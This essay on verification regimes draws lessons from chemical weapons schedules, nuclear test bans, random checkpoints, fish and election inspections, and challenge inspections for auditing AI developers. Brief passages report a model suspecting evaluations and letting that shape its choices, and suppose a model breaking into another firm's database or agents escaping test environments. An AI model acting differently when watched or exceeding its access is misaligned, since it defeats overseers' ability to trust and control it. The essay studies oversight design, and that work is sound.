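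Inspectors cannot visit every place that holds something toxic, so routine checks start from three lists of chemicals called schedules. India's National Authority CWC's *Fundamental Provisions* explains that negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness. States declare the plants that handle these chemicals, and the OPCW inspects those plants. Some checks also reach factories that make unlisted organic chemicals. The treaty text, which the Parliament of Canada reproduces, specifies that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The general purpose criterion determines what counts as a violation.

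In practice, people tend to treat the lists as the definition. The U.S. government predicted that most states would use the schedules to decide what counts as a chemical weapon, and the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, showed how that could cause trouble. The Novichok nerve agent used on him was not on the schedules, although using it as a weapon was already illegal. Member states agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok entries, which took effect on 7 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) notes that states must now declare the agent used on Skripal.

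Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW (2020) reported that the traces in Navalny's blood and urine resembled two of the newly listed groups of chemicals, but that the agent itself was not on the list. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2021) quoted the point about the agent not being listed while complaining about Western demands for an explanation.

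Alexei Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and accused Russia of killing him. Russia denied it and told the OPCW that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. That argument is weak. A toxin is a toxic chemical, as Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) points out, so the Convention's definition covers epibatidine whether or not it is listed.

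The evidence that the lists pushed poisoners towards unlisted agents is thin. A poisoner may prefer a rare substance because doctors are less likely to recognise it. One murder also takes so little poison that routine factory inspections would probably have missed it even if the substance had been on the schedules. The cases do show that an accused government could use a gap in the list as an extra argument, and that its accusers could cite the broad definition in reply.

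Putting a weapon on a list does not help if a state leaves it out of its declaration. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the Assad government's chemical weapons programme in Syria. That government had never declared the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

### The tests that went underground

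Negotiators sometimes leave a category out because it is hard to check. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations.

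They did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both countries kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

This required no cheating, because underground testing was legal. The treaty was arguably still a success by one measure, since underground tests spread much less radioactive fallout than tests in the atmosphere. But if the aim was to stop both countries from developing new warheads, the treaty left them a way to continue.

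An AI agreement could repeat this compromise by covering only training and leaving out the use of finished models, which is harder to check. It might still be worth signing, and the omission need not be permanent. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

### The case against breadth

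A broad duty can be too vague to follow. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement but bans riot control agents as a method of warfare, so the same chemical may be legal or illegal depending on its use. In its analysis, the U.S. government has tried to narrow the law-enforcement exception by pointing out that nobody could justify using nerve gas to recapture escaped prisoners, but people will still disagree about milder cases. A company that has promised not to create "unreasonable risk" with AI faces the same difficulty, and its staff may reasonably want to know in advance what they have to do.

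Vague duties also make it easier to accuse selectively. The Biological Weapons Convention bans toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. Russia brought a complaint about American biological programmes in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it. According to the Lieber Institute article, the process is so politicised that it is unlikely to deal with real violations. The five governments that accused Russia over epibatidine thought it had violated this treaty too, but they took the case to the OPCW, which can investigate.

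Selectively withholding information is harder to notice. In the year before the Gulf War, several governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's secret enrichment programme, but none gave the IAEA evidence about where to look. They may not have known the locations, but a reviewer with a broad mandate and a small staff still depends heavily on tips, so people with information partly decide who gets reviewed.

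Broad mandates also cost money. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) found that member states wanted the IAEA to search for undeclared plants but had held its budget flat since 1985. In 1999 the agency had more than 900 facilities under safeguards and carried out just over 2,200 inspections, or between two and three per facility. The Office thought that ruling out hidden plants was probably more important than small improvements at declared ones, but warned that if checks at declared plants became too weak, states would again be tempted to divert material from them. The two-area model leads to the same conclusion.

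The hardest objection to answer is that findings under a broad mandate are easy to dispute. Even under a precise rule, inspectors can sometimes prove a violation but can never prove full compliance. Under a rule about purpose, proving a violation is also difficult because someone has to rule out innocent explanations. The Czech Republic (2026) did this for Navalny by arguing that epibatidine, a frog toxin, does not occur naturally in Russia and that nothing benign could explain its presence in the prisoner's body. This argument would be much less convincing for a common industrial chemical, and AI models are closer to that case because almost every model has legitimate uses.

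Strong evidence did not end that dispute. In March 2026, Korczynski alleged on Germany's behalf that Russia had a second undeclared chemical weapons programme, and asked Russia to explain (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026). On 25 November, a Russian diplomat was still saying that accusations of Russian violations of the Convention were unconvincing and manipulated, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026).

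Opponents of an agreement can exploit this kind of uncertainty. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle its seismic signal, though the technique was difficult. Critics of a full ban argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters stressed this difficulty and how much a cheater stood to lose. Daley expects the same argument over limits on compute, with some people treating every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement cannot be verified.

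The usual reply to these objections is to combine a broad prohibition with a short list for routine checks, as the chemical treaty does. The list shows honest parties what to prepare for and keeps costs down, while the prohibition covers whatever the list misses. Reviewers can then revise the list as they learn. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* allows for this by including, among the grounds for adding a chemical, that it closely resembles a listed one in structure and has comparable properties.

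Revision can be slow, however. The Novichok entries took effect about 27 months after the Skripal poisoning in March 2018. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about twelvefold in 27 months, so a list of AI models or compute thresholds would need a much faster revision procedure.

### One pledge, drafted twice

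Two invented drafts of the same pledge show what the choice would mean for an AI developer. The first is a checklist:

> Before we release a model to the public, we will test whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. We will publish the results, and we will not release a model that fails.

The second is broad:

> We will not train or use any model, released or not, in a way that creates a serious and foreseeable risk to people outside the company. This includes work that others do for us. For every model, we will record what we use it for, which systems it can access and what safeguards apply, and we will show these records to our auditor.

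Suppose a developer finishes a powerful model in March and keeps it for internal use. The table shows what happens to the model under each draft for the rest of the year.

| What happens | Checklist pledge | Broad pledge |
|---|---|---|
| March: staff start using the model to write code and run experiments | No duty | The company must record the use and the safeguards |
| May: a team lets it work on the open internet without a person approving each step | No duty | The company must update the record and consider whether the risk is serious |
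| June: a contractor uses it to produce training data | No duty | The same duties apply to the contractor's work |
| July: the model gets into another firm's database, but does no lasting damage | No breach | A breach if the risk was serious and foreseeable |
| December: the company releases a smaller model trained on the first one's output | The company must test the smaller model | The company must have records for both models |

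If the smaller model passes its tests, the company has kept the checklist pledge in full, even though its other model broke into someone's database. The broad pledge applies from March onwards. It also avoids the question at the centre of the EU's dispute over unreleased models, because it does not depend on a release.

The broad pledge is harder to apply to the July entry. The company could argue that the risk was not serious because nobody lost anything, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The second argument has been much weaker since the Hugging Face break-in, but an auditor might still fail to rebut the first. The auditor could more easily show that the company had no record of giving the model internet access in May. That would be a clear breach, and the auditor could establish it without judging how dangerous the model was. Much of the broad pledge's practical force would therefore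 come from its sentence about records.

An auditor who relies on records the company prepares for the audit could repeat the problem at Tuwaitha, where the mandate covered everything but inspectors saw only the agreed places. The auditor would need a complete list of the models the company is training and running, taken directly from the systems that schedule its computing. The auditor could then use compute accounting to check whether the listed models account for all the work the chips did.

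A large developer may train many models, most of them small experiments. Recording all of them automatically should take little work, but examining each one would take a lot, so the broad pledge also needs a short list of models to check routinely. The auditor might examine the models that use the most compute inside the company, those that can act on the internet without a person's approval, and any that are more capable than the best released model. It would examine other models only if something seemed wrong. The auditor should be able to add to the list within weeks and without the company's consent, since the two-area model predicts that a company would resist the most useful additions.

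Companies have a legitimate reason to prefer the checklist, since they can prove they followed it. Under the broad pledge, even a developer with excellent safeguards could never show that it had avoided every serious risk, and it might face lawsuits over the meaning of a word like "foreseeable". Precise record-keeping duties reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Rival states would find it much harder to accept a pledge covering every model in use, because a record of what each model does and which systems it can reach would reveal military and intelligence work. Daley describes how such fears can escalate. A state that worries about spying restricts access, which leaves its rival uncertain. The rival then demands more access, and the first state becomes more worried. States would therefore probably begin with a narrow list of obligations, such as declaring training runs above a certain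 size, and leave most uses of existing models outside the agreement.

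## Unannounced and rotating checks

If an auditor examines the same short list of models every time, the developer soon learns which models nobody will examine. In the two-area model, choosing the area to inspect by coin toss solved this problem, provided that inspectors were nearly certain to detect violations wherever they went. Researchers have tried similar schemes on drunk drivers, fish vendors and political parties. They chose where to check by lottery and also measured what happened elsewhere, so their experiments are better evidence on displacement than the studies of naming and shaming.

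### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) describes a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Local police chiefs first named the three best places for a checkpoint. A lottery then assigned some police stations to hold every checkpoint at the best place and others to rotate among all three. It also set the number of checkpoints at one, two or three a week. The campaign covered 40 police stations in a first phase and 183 in a second, according to the trial's registration (Banerjee, 2017). Of these, 76 held no checkpoints and served as a control group.

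Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The estimates cover each police station's whole area, so a drunk driver who switched to another local road would not have counted as an improvement. The rotating teams did better even though they spent many nights at places the police chiefs had ranked second or third.

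Drivers learned about the crackdown and changed their behaviour. If they had learned slowly, the police could have done well by staying at the best place until drivers noticed. Banerjee and colleagues estimated how fast drivers learned and calculated that half of the checks should be on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The registration also reports an analysis in which rotating checkpoints cut accidents by 29 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent. Fixed checkpoints may have had a small effect that the trial could not detect.

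### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when this overfished species reproduces. In 2015, the fisheries agency let Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak choose by lottery which vendors its inspectors would visit, an experiment they report in *Slippery Fish* (2022). The vendors travel in groups, called circuits, between open-air markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the 106 circuits. Some inspectors kept to a fixed weekly schedule and others changed their days, and some came once a week and others twice. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

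To measure sales, the researchers sent people who posed as customers and tried to buy hake on about 900 visits. Unpredictable inspections reduced the likelihood that a stall would sell hake by 19 percentage points compared with circuits without inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

Vendors adapted to the inspections. They tended to sell more hake at markets that inspectors had not visited, although this evidence is weaker because the inspectors, not the lottery, chose the market within each circuit. Some vendors hid the fish or passed it off as stock frozen before the ban, which inspectors treated more leniently. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were doing one or the other. Inspections on their own cut open sales of fresh hake by 18 points. Including hidden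 and supposedly frozen fish reduces the fall to 13 points, which is not statistically significant.

Weekly inspections cut sales by 16 points and twice-weekly ones by only 7, though that gap could be chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had expected that frequent visits might backfire, because a vendor learns from each visit both how often inspectors come and what they overlook. Let *v* be the gain from selling hake, *F* the fine, and *q* the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit. Hiding the fish costs *c* and avoids the fine with probability *g*. The vendor's expected gain is then

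selling openly: *v* − *Fq*

selling from hiding: *v* − *Fq*(1 − *g*) − *c*

Suppose *v* is 10, *F* is 50, *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 1. Selling openly loses 5. Selling from hiding loses 6 if the vendor does not know how to avoid the fine, so the vendor stops selling. If several visits raise *g* to 0.6, selling from hiding gains 3 and the vendor starts again. More visits also raise *q*, which discourages selling, so they can increase or reduce selling overall.

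The experiment lasted only a month, and in the researchers' simulations frequent inspections eventually do better again, so the Chilean result doesn't show that auditors should visit AI developers rarely. A better response to it would be for inspectors to be stricter about frozen fish.

A separate campaign that told shoppers about the ban reduced sales by about 13 points on its own. Vendors who faced only this campaign did not hide or freeze their fish. Hiding it would not have brought back the customers who no longer wanted hake.

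### Election observers in Ghana

Political parties are better organised than fish vendors and can move people around. Before Ghana's 2008 election, they had a reason to pad the voters' register, since extra votes look suspicious without extra names. The Electoral Commission expected 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million, although some of them were only trying to replace lost cards.

In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln used two lotteries to study how observers affect electoral fraud. The first chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. The second chose about a quarter of the electoral areas within those 13 constituencies for unannounced visits. The researchers needed the constituencies without observers because comparing neighbouring areas alone would not have shown whether fraud had stopped or moved next door.

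Registration grew by 3.5 percentage points less in observed areas than in unobserved areas of the same constituency. But each observed area within 5 km added 2.7 points to an unobserved area's growth. Party agents often transported supporters by van or bus, so the agents could take them to the next registration centre. Growth was also 4.1 points lower across constituencies with observers than across those without, though the evidence for this is weaker (*p* = 0.086).

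Together, these estimates imply that registration in an unobserved area with one observed neighbour still grew by 1.4 points less than in an area in a constituency without observers. Observers displaced some registrations but reduced the total by an estimated 4,600 in the 13 constituencies. An analysis that ignored neighbouring areas found no clear effect. However, registration growth is an indirect measure of fraud, because many of the new names were genuine.

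Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* summarises a larger experiment that followed at the 2012 election. Researchers sent observers to 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the polling stations in a constituency, and the public learned which stations had one only when the polls opened. The researchers measured fraud by ballot stuffing and by overvoting, where more people voted at a station than were registered there. Fraud was about 60 per cent less likely at observed stations. Even in constituencies with many observers, overvoting rose by only 13 per cent at the unobserved stations.

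### When improvement spreads

That modest average combines very different results. In party strongholds, much of the fraud moved to unobserved stations, while in competitive constituencies fraud fell at unobserved stations too. The researchers suspect that parties can relocate fraud more easily in their strongholds because they have better information and closer local ties there.

*Electoral fraud or violence*, an article on the same election, found that both fraud and violence fell at stations with observers, but that in competitive constituencies, where the improvement had spread, party activists moved violence to stations without observers. Moving violence takes less local organisation than moving fraud. Someone who measured only fraud would have missed this displacement.

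In Chile, the researchers found no sign that inspections pushed hake sales into other markets. Uninspected markets linked to inspected ones seemed to sell slightly less hake, although the estimates were imprecise. Evasion did spread a little, as about 4 per cent of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 km of an inspected circuit hid or froze fish, compared with none further away. In Rajasthan, the reductions in accidents and deaths lasted beyond the end of the campaign.

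Other experiments had worse results. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite one in which intensive policing pushed crime into nearby areas and left total violent crime unchanged. They also cite a scheme to penalise nurses who neglected their duties. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and after 18 months it had no effect.

These differences suggest that displacement happens only when offenders know where the checks are and have somewhere else to go. People who are unsure how far a check extends may behave better even in places it does not reach, and rotating the checks helps to keep them unsure.

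### Preventive visits to places of detention

Prison monitoring has used unpredictable visits for years. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002), in force since 2006, sets up an international Subcommittee of 25 independent experts and requires each member state to create or designate a national visiting body independent of the government. Both bodies make preventive visits, which require no complaint or suspicion, unlike the inspections in the next section.

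Both bodies may enter any place, official or not, where the state holds people against their will or knowingly lets someone else do so. The state must tell them how many detainees and places of detention there are. They choose which places to visit and which detainees to interview, and can hold the interviews in private. A government can object to a Subcommittee visit to a particular place only temporarily and on urgent grounds, such as serious disorder there, and declaring a state of emergency is not enough by itself.

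The Subcommittee publishes its programme of country visits and notifies the governments concerned so that they can make practical arrangements. Its visitors can still go to places the government does not expect. National bodies work in the country all year, and the Protocol does not oblige them to announce their visits.

The Subcommittee sends its report to the government in confidence and publishes it if the government asks. If the government releases part of the report, the Subcommittee may release the rest. If the government refuses to cooperate or to act on the recommendations, the UN Committee against Torture can publish the report or make a public statement. States must publish the annual reports of their national bodies.

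Confidentiality makes it easier for governments to accept visits, but it lets them keep a damaging report private for a long time. Visitors cannot inspect a secret site unless they learn that it exists. Some authorities also refuse access, as in 2022, when the Subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia after officials blocked it from several places of detention. Even so, Carver and Handley found that monitoring was associated with less torture.

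### Random samples in AI audits

An auditor of an AI company could have similar freedom to choose. The auditor would pick models at random from a complete inventory, then dates, then logs (stored records of what a model received and did) from those dates. They could also sample internal uses this way, for instance by picking a team and a week and asking to see everything the team used models for that week.

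Much of the sample should come from ordinary work rather than staged tests, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which weakens outcome monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic judged that such suspicion had shaped a choice by the model in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts.

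Logs also give AI auditors an advantage over fish inspectors, who can see only what a vendor is selling on the day they visit. An auditor who arrives in December can choose to examine a day in May. The company can know about the visit in advance, as long as it cannot predict the sample or alter the logs after learning what is in it. To help prevent undetected changes, the company could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them. The fingerprints would not reveal activity that the company never logged.

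The company should still know the rules and be able to check that the auditor did not single it out. The auditor could publish the selection method in advance and take the random numbers from a public lottery held after the company has submitted its fingerprints.

If a share *f* of the records contains a violation and the auditor examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is about

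1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of records with a violation | 30 records examined | 100 records examined | 300 records examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 per cent | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1 per cent | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The figures in the table apply only if the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If they recognise only half, the 95 per cent chance of detection falls to 78 per cent. If the company has left the offending model off the inventory, the chance is zero however many records the auditor examines.

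Random sampling finds common violations well but often misses rare ones. This is a serious limitation for AI, where one rare event, such as the Hugging Face break-in, may matter more than hundreds of minor breaches. Random sampling should therefore supplement the auditor's short list of routine checks. The even split that Banerjee and colleagues calculated for Rajasthan may not suit AI, but every model should have some chance of selection.

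Auditors should also be wary of treating some categories more leniently than others. In Chile, vendors began calling their fresh fish frozen once they saw that inspectors were softer on frozen fish. If auditors go easy on whatever a company calls research, the company has a reason to call more of its work research.

The White House accord's commitments don't specify how auditors should choose what to examine, but the companies could write random selection into the auditors' contracts.

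### A few large companies instead of many small offenders

The drivers and fish vendors were numerous, and each had limited experience of the checks. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and they can pool what their teams learn about an audit, take legal advice on its limits and hire former auditors. In this they are more like the Ghanaian parties in their strongholds, where the most fraud moved. Rival states also have intelligence services. Surprise will probably wear off faster with these companies and states than it did in Rajasthan.

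The penalties differ too. A Chilean vendor risked two weeks' earnings, while a company that breaks a voluntary pledge may risk only embarrassment. By Lazear's reasoning, that penalty may be too small for unpredictable checks to work. Similarly, in the *Slippery Fish* model, an agency that can make only a few inspections does better in the long run by concentrating them on one market.

Average effects are also less reassuring when there are few offenders and one failure could do great harm. A 17 per cent fall in night accidents saves many lives across a state the size of Rajasthan, but the same fall in the number of AI agents that break out of their test environments might not be nearly enough.

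Checks are easier in some ways because there are so few companies. Auditors can visit all of them, and a developer cannot avoid inspection the way a driver can avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. A developer's work also leaves far more records than a fish stall's.

Six companies are too few for a trial like the one in Rajasthan, but auditors could randomly choose teams within each company for close review and then track how much compute every team uses for unreleased models. If risky work fell in the chosen teams and rose in the others, that would be evidence of displacement. Teams in one company share staff and managers, so the unchosen teams might become more careful too, and the comparison would then understate how much the audits helped.

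## Challenge inspections

An auditor can draw a random sample only from the models, records or sites on a list. If someone suspects that the list leaves out a site, the obvious check is to go there before its owner can clear it. In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site, declared or not, at short notice and at another party's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to request such an inspection of any other member. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers this right the most significant part of the treaty.

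### From the request to the verdict

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention asks members to try to settle their doubts by consultation first, but they can request an inspection without doing so. The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 governments. It must describe the site and the suspected violation, and give the evidence. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the requesting state need not have been harmed itself, and that the accused state is not allowed to refuse the inspection.

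The Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 governments, so an accused state cannot stop an inspection with the support of one powerful ally, or even twenty. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, contrasts this rule with the one for the Council's other decisions of substance, which need two-thirds in favour.

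The treaty's verification annex sets the rest of the timetable.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns which site the team will visit | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the team's arrival |
| The team reaches the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of its arrival |
| The team gets inside | Within 108 hours of its arrival |
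| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The team submits preliminary findings | Within 72 hours of returning to base |
| The final report is ready | Within 30 days of the inspection |

The gap before entry is long because the two sides may disagree about the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The requesting state proposes one, and the host can propose another. While they negotiate, the inspectors watch the site's exits. They can search departing lorries, but not people or private cars, and can take air and soil samples just outside the fence. In the slowest case, inspectors enter five days after the notice. That is long enough to move equipment, but someone may see it leave, and nerve agents leave traces that are hard to remove.

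Once inside, the team works under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask that sample analysis show only whether banned chemicals are present, and that inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host closes off an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is there.

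The Council then reviews the report and decides whether the accused state broke the treaty. It also considers whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the cost. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand a remedy by a set date. The full membership can suspend some of the offender's rights or recommend collective measures, and grave cases can go to the UN Security Council.

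### Why nobody has asked for one

The treaty took effect in 1997, and Bertha found that no member had requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. That does not seem to have changed. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) still describes challenge inspections as going unused when a great power backs the violator.

There were many accusations. In the treaty's early years, the United States accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, just after UN investigators confirmed a large chemical attack in Ghouta, near Damascus. In 2017, a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for an attack with the nerve agent sarin at Khan Sheikhoun.

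Fear of being wrong may explain the American restraint over Iran. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state is all but cleared, even if the weapons were hidden nearby. The fear also grows with time. Bertha expects the first challenge inspection to attract enormous attention, so an unclear result would do more damage now than in 1998. But fear of being wrong cannot be the main explanation for restraint over Syria, where the evidence was strong and other governments were already making public accusations.

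The patron explanation fits Syria better, although Russia could not have blocked an inspection under the Council's voting rule. But it could weaken the consequences. After the joint team blamed Syria, Russia attacked the team's methods and used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate. A government that expects this may see little point in requesting an inspection. The patron explanation is still hard to test, because nobody has requested an inspection of a state without a patron either.

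A request can also expose intelligence, because evidence strong enough to persuade the Council may reveal what a satellite can detect or who an informant is. This concern is plausible, and in 1990 governments did withhold from the IAEA what they knew about Iraq's purchases. But a concern about secrecy naturally leaves little public evidence.

The best-supported explanation is that governments preferred other procedures. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, says the organisation avoided calling administrative failures "non-compliance" and offered help instead. For Syria, the OPCW created a fact-finding mission in 2014 that could investigate reported attacks without waiting for a member's formal accusation. Another team worked through the gaps in Syria's declarations, and a later one identified who was responsible for attacks.

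These substitutes needed more cooperation from Syria than a challenge inspection formally requires, but it isn't clear that a challenge inspection would have worked better. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a reported chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes. The fact-finding mission arrived in Syria that month but could not enter Douma for almost a week. Challenge inspectors would have had a stronger right to enter, but they would have faced the same soldiers on the roads.

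In 2013, the Council also approved a special procedure for Syria that was easier to start than a challenge inspection. Any member could name a suspicious site, and inspectors would go there unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. Bertha found no record that anyone used it, so the formality of Article IX cannot be the whole problem. Perhaps governments did not know where to send the inspectors, in which case a stronger right of entry would not have helped.

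### Can an unused power deter?

A government thinking of hiding weapons has to consider that any other member might demand an inspection within days. It might decide not to take the risk, and nobody would know that it had been deterred. The OPCW keeps trained inspectors and holds mock inspections with its members, which makes the threat more credible.

In the two-area model, the effect of challenge inspections depends heavily on whether anyone expects a request. If an inspection of a hidden site would find a violation 80 per cent of the time, but the chance of a request is only 5 per cent, inspections add 0.04 to the chance of detection in area 2, raising it from 0.1 to 0.14. With detection in area 1 at 0.6, total violations fall from 5.67 to 5.53. If the chance of a request were 50 per cent, the total would fall to 4.33.

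After 29 years without a request for a challenge inspection, a government might reasonably put the chance of one nearer 5 per cent than 50. Syria's government kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and kept bombs it had never declared, so the threat of inspection did not deter it. Other members may have been more cautious, but the record does not show how many of them wanted to cheat. Bertha expects whatever deterrence there is to fade.

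If each party to an AI agreement had a yearly allowance of short-notice visits and used most of it, inspections would become routine, and asking for one would no longer amount to an accusation. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet successor states carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty.

### Romania's invitation and North Korea's refusal

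The IAEA can similarly demand what it calls a special inspection, without any state having to accuse another. It can do so when the information a state provides and the results of routine visits are not enough to show that the state has declared all its nuclear material. In February 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency's board reaffirmed that this power extended to undeclared sites.

The agency used the power in Romania that year at the request of the new government, which had replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship and wanted the old regime's nuclear work examined. Inspectors established that scientists had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985. The agency reported this to the Security Council for information only, and Romania suffered no penalty. It was an easy case, because those in power had good reason to expose the people they had overthrown.

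North Korea was the difficult case. Samples had already contradicted its account of how often it had separated plutonium. Two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, seemed to hold waste that would show how much plutonium it had made, and American satellite photographs suggested someone had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military.

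In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 a deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production and put off inspections of the two disputed sites, which the agency never got to inspect. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

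The refusal strengthened the suspicion that North Korea was hiding something, but it did not reveal how much plutonium there was, which is what the inspectors had wanted to know. How much anyone can infer from a refusal depends on how often innocent parties refuse. Suppose that outsiders think a state is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that a guilty state would refuse 90 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 50 to 90 per cent. If an innocent state would refuse 60 per cent of the time, because it has military secrets to protect, the chance of guilt rises only to 60 per cent.

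Managed access is useful even when a state turns inspectors away. If the rules protect unrelated secrets, an innocent state has fewer reasons to refuse, so a refusal is stronger evidence of misconduct. Until such rules exist for AI, innocent states will often refuse inspections, because a file that can be copied in minutes may be worth billions of dollars.

### Two designs for AI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country can request one if it has credible information about dangerous AI work. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The accuser and the accused choose inspectors they both accept from lists prepared in advance. No country has to accept more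 than 20 of these inspections a year. The draft also requires declared data centres to be reachable from an international airport within, for instance, 12 hours.

The draft's weak point is that the Council must approve an inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The chemical treaty, by contrast, lets an inspection proceed unless a large majority objects. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the treaty body's data and leaving them free to use satellites and spies. As a last resort, it also permits them to sabotage or bomb an offender's facilities, so a vetoed inspection could push a dispute towards an attack.

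The chemical treaty's rule would work even in a council of two countries. The accused country alone could not reach the three-quarters of votes needed to block an inspection, so each could inspect the other on demand, and the limit of 20 inspections a year would prevent harassment. It is unclear whether either government would sign such a treaty.

In a proposal from a research sprint at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest inspections that would not need an accuser. A permanent organisation would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with whatever data centres volunteer. An anomaly in the compute data would automatically trigger an inspection, without a government having to request it.

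If anomalies in data triggered inspections automatically, no government would have to risk embarrassment, offend a great power or reveal a source by requesting one. That would address several of the reasons why no government has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. Politics would still play a part, because governments would have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and each would want a definition that its own sites rarely met. A violator with a powerful ally might still escape punishment. Because the trigger depends on data, it works best at data centres that already report. A large hidden site might show up in electricity records, but a small one could look like any other warehouse, and finding it would still take a tip.

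### Inside a suspected data centre

Suppose a country suspects that an undeclared building holds several thousand AI chips. Inspectors who walk through the building can count the servers, read serial numbers and compare them with the chip register. The power supply and cooling show how much hardware the building could support. The cabling shows whether the chips work as one large cluster, which training usually requires.

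Finding out what the chips were doing last week is harder. Staff can stop a job in seconds and delete its files soon after, and a deleted training run, unlike nerve agent, may leave no trace. Removing the chips takes longer. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so servers holding 100,000 chips weigh more than 1,600 tonnes, and staff could not remove them unnoticed in a day. Servers holding 1,000 chips weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit on one or two lorries. Watching the exits therefore matters most at small sites, which are also the hardest to find.

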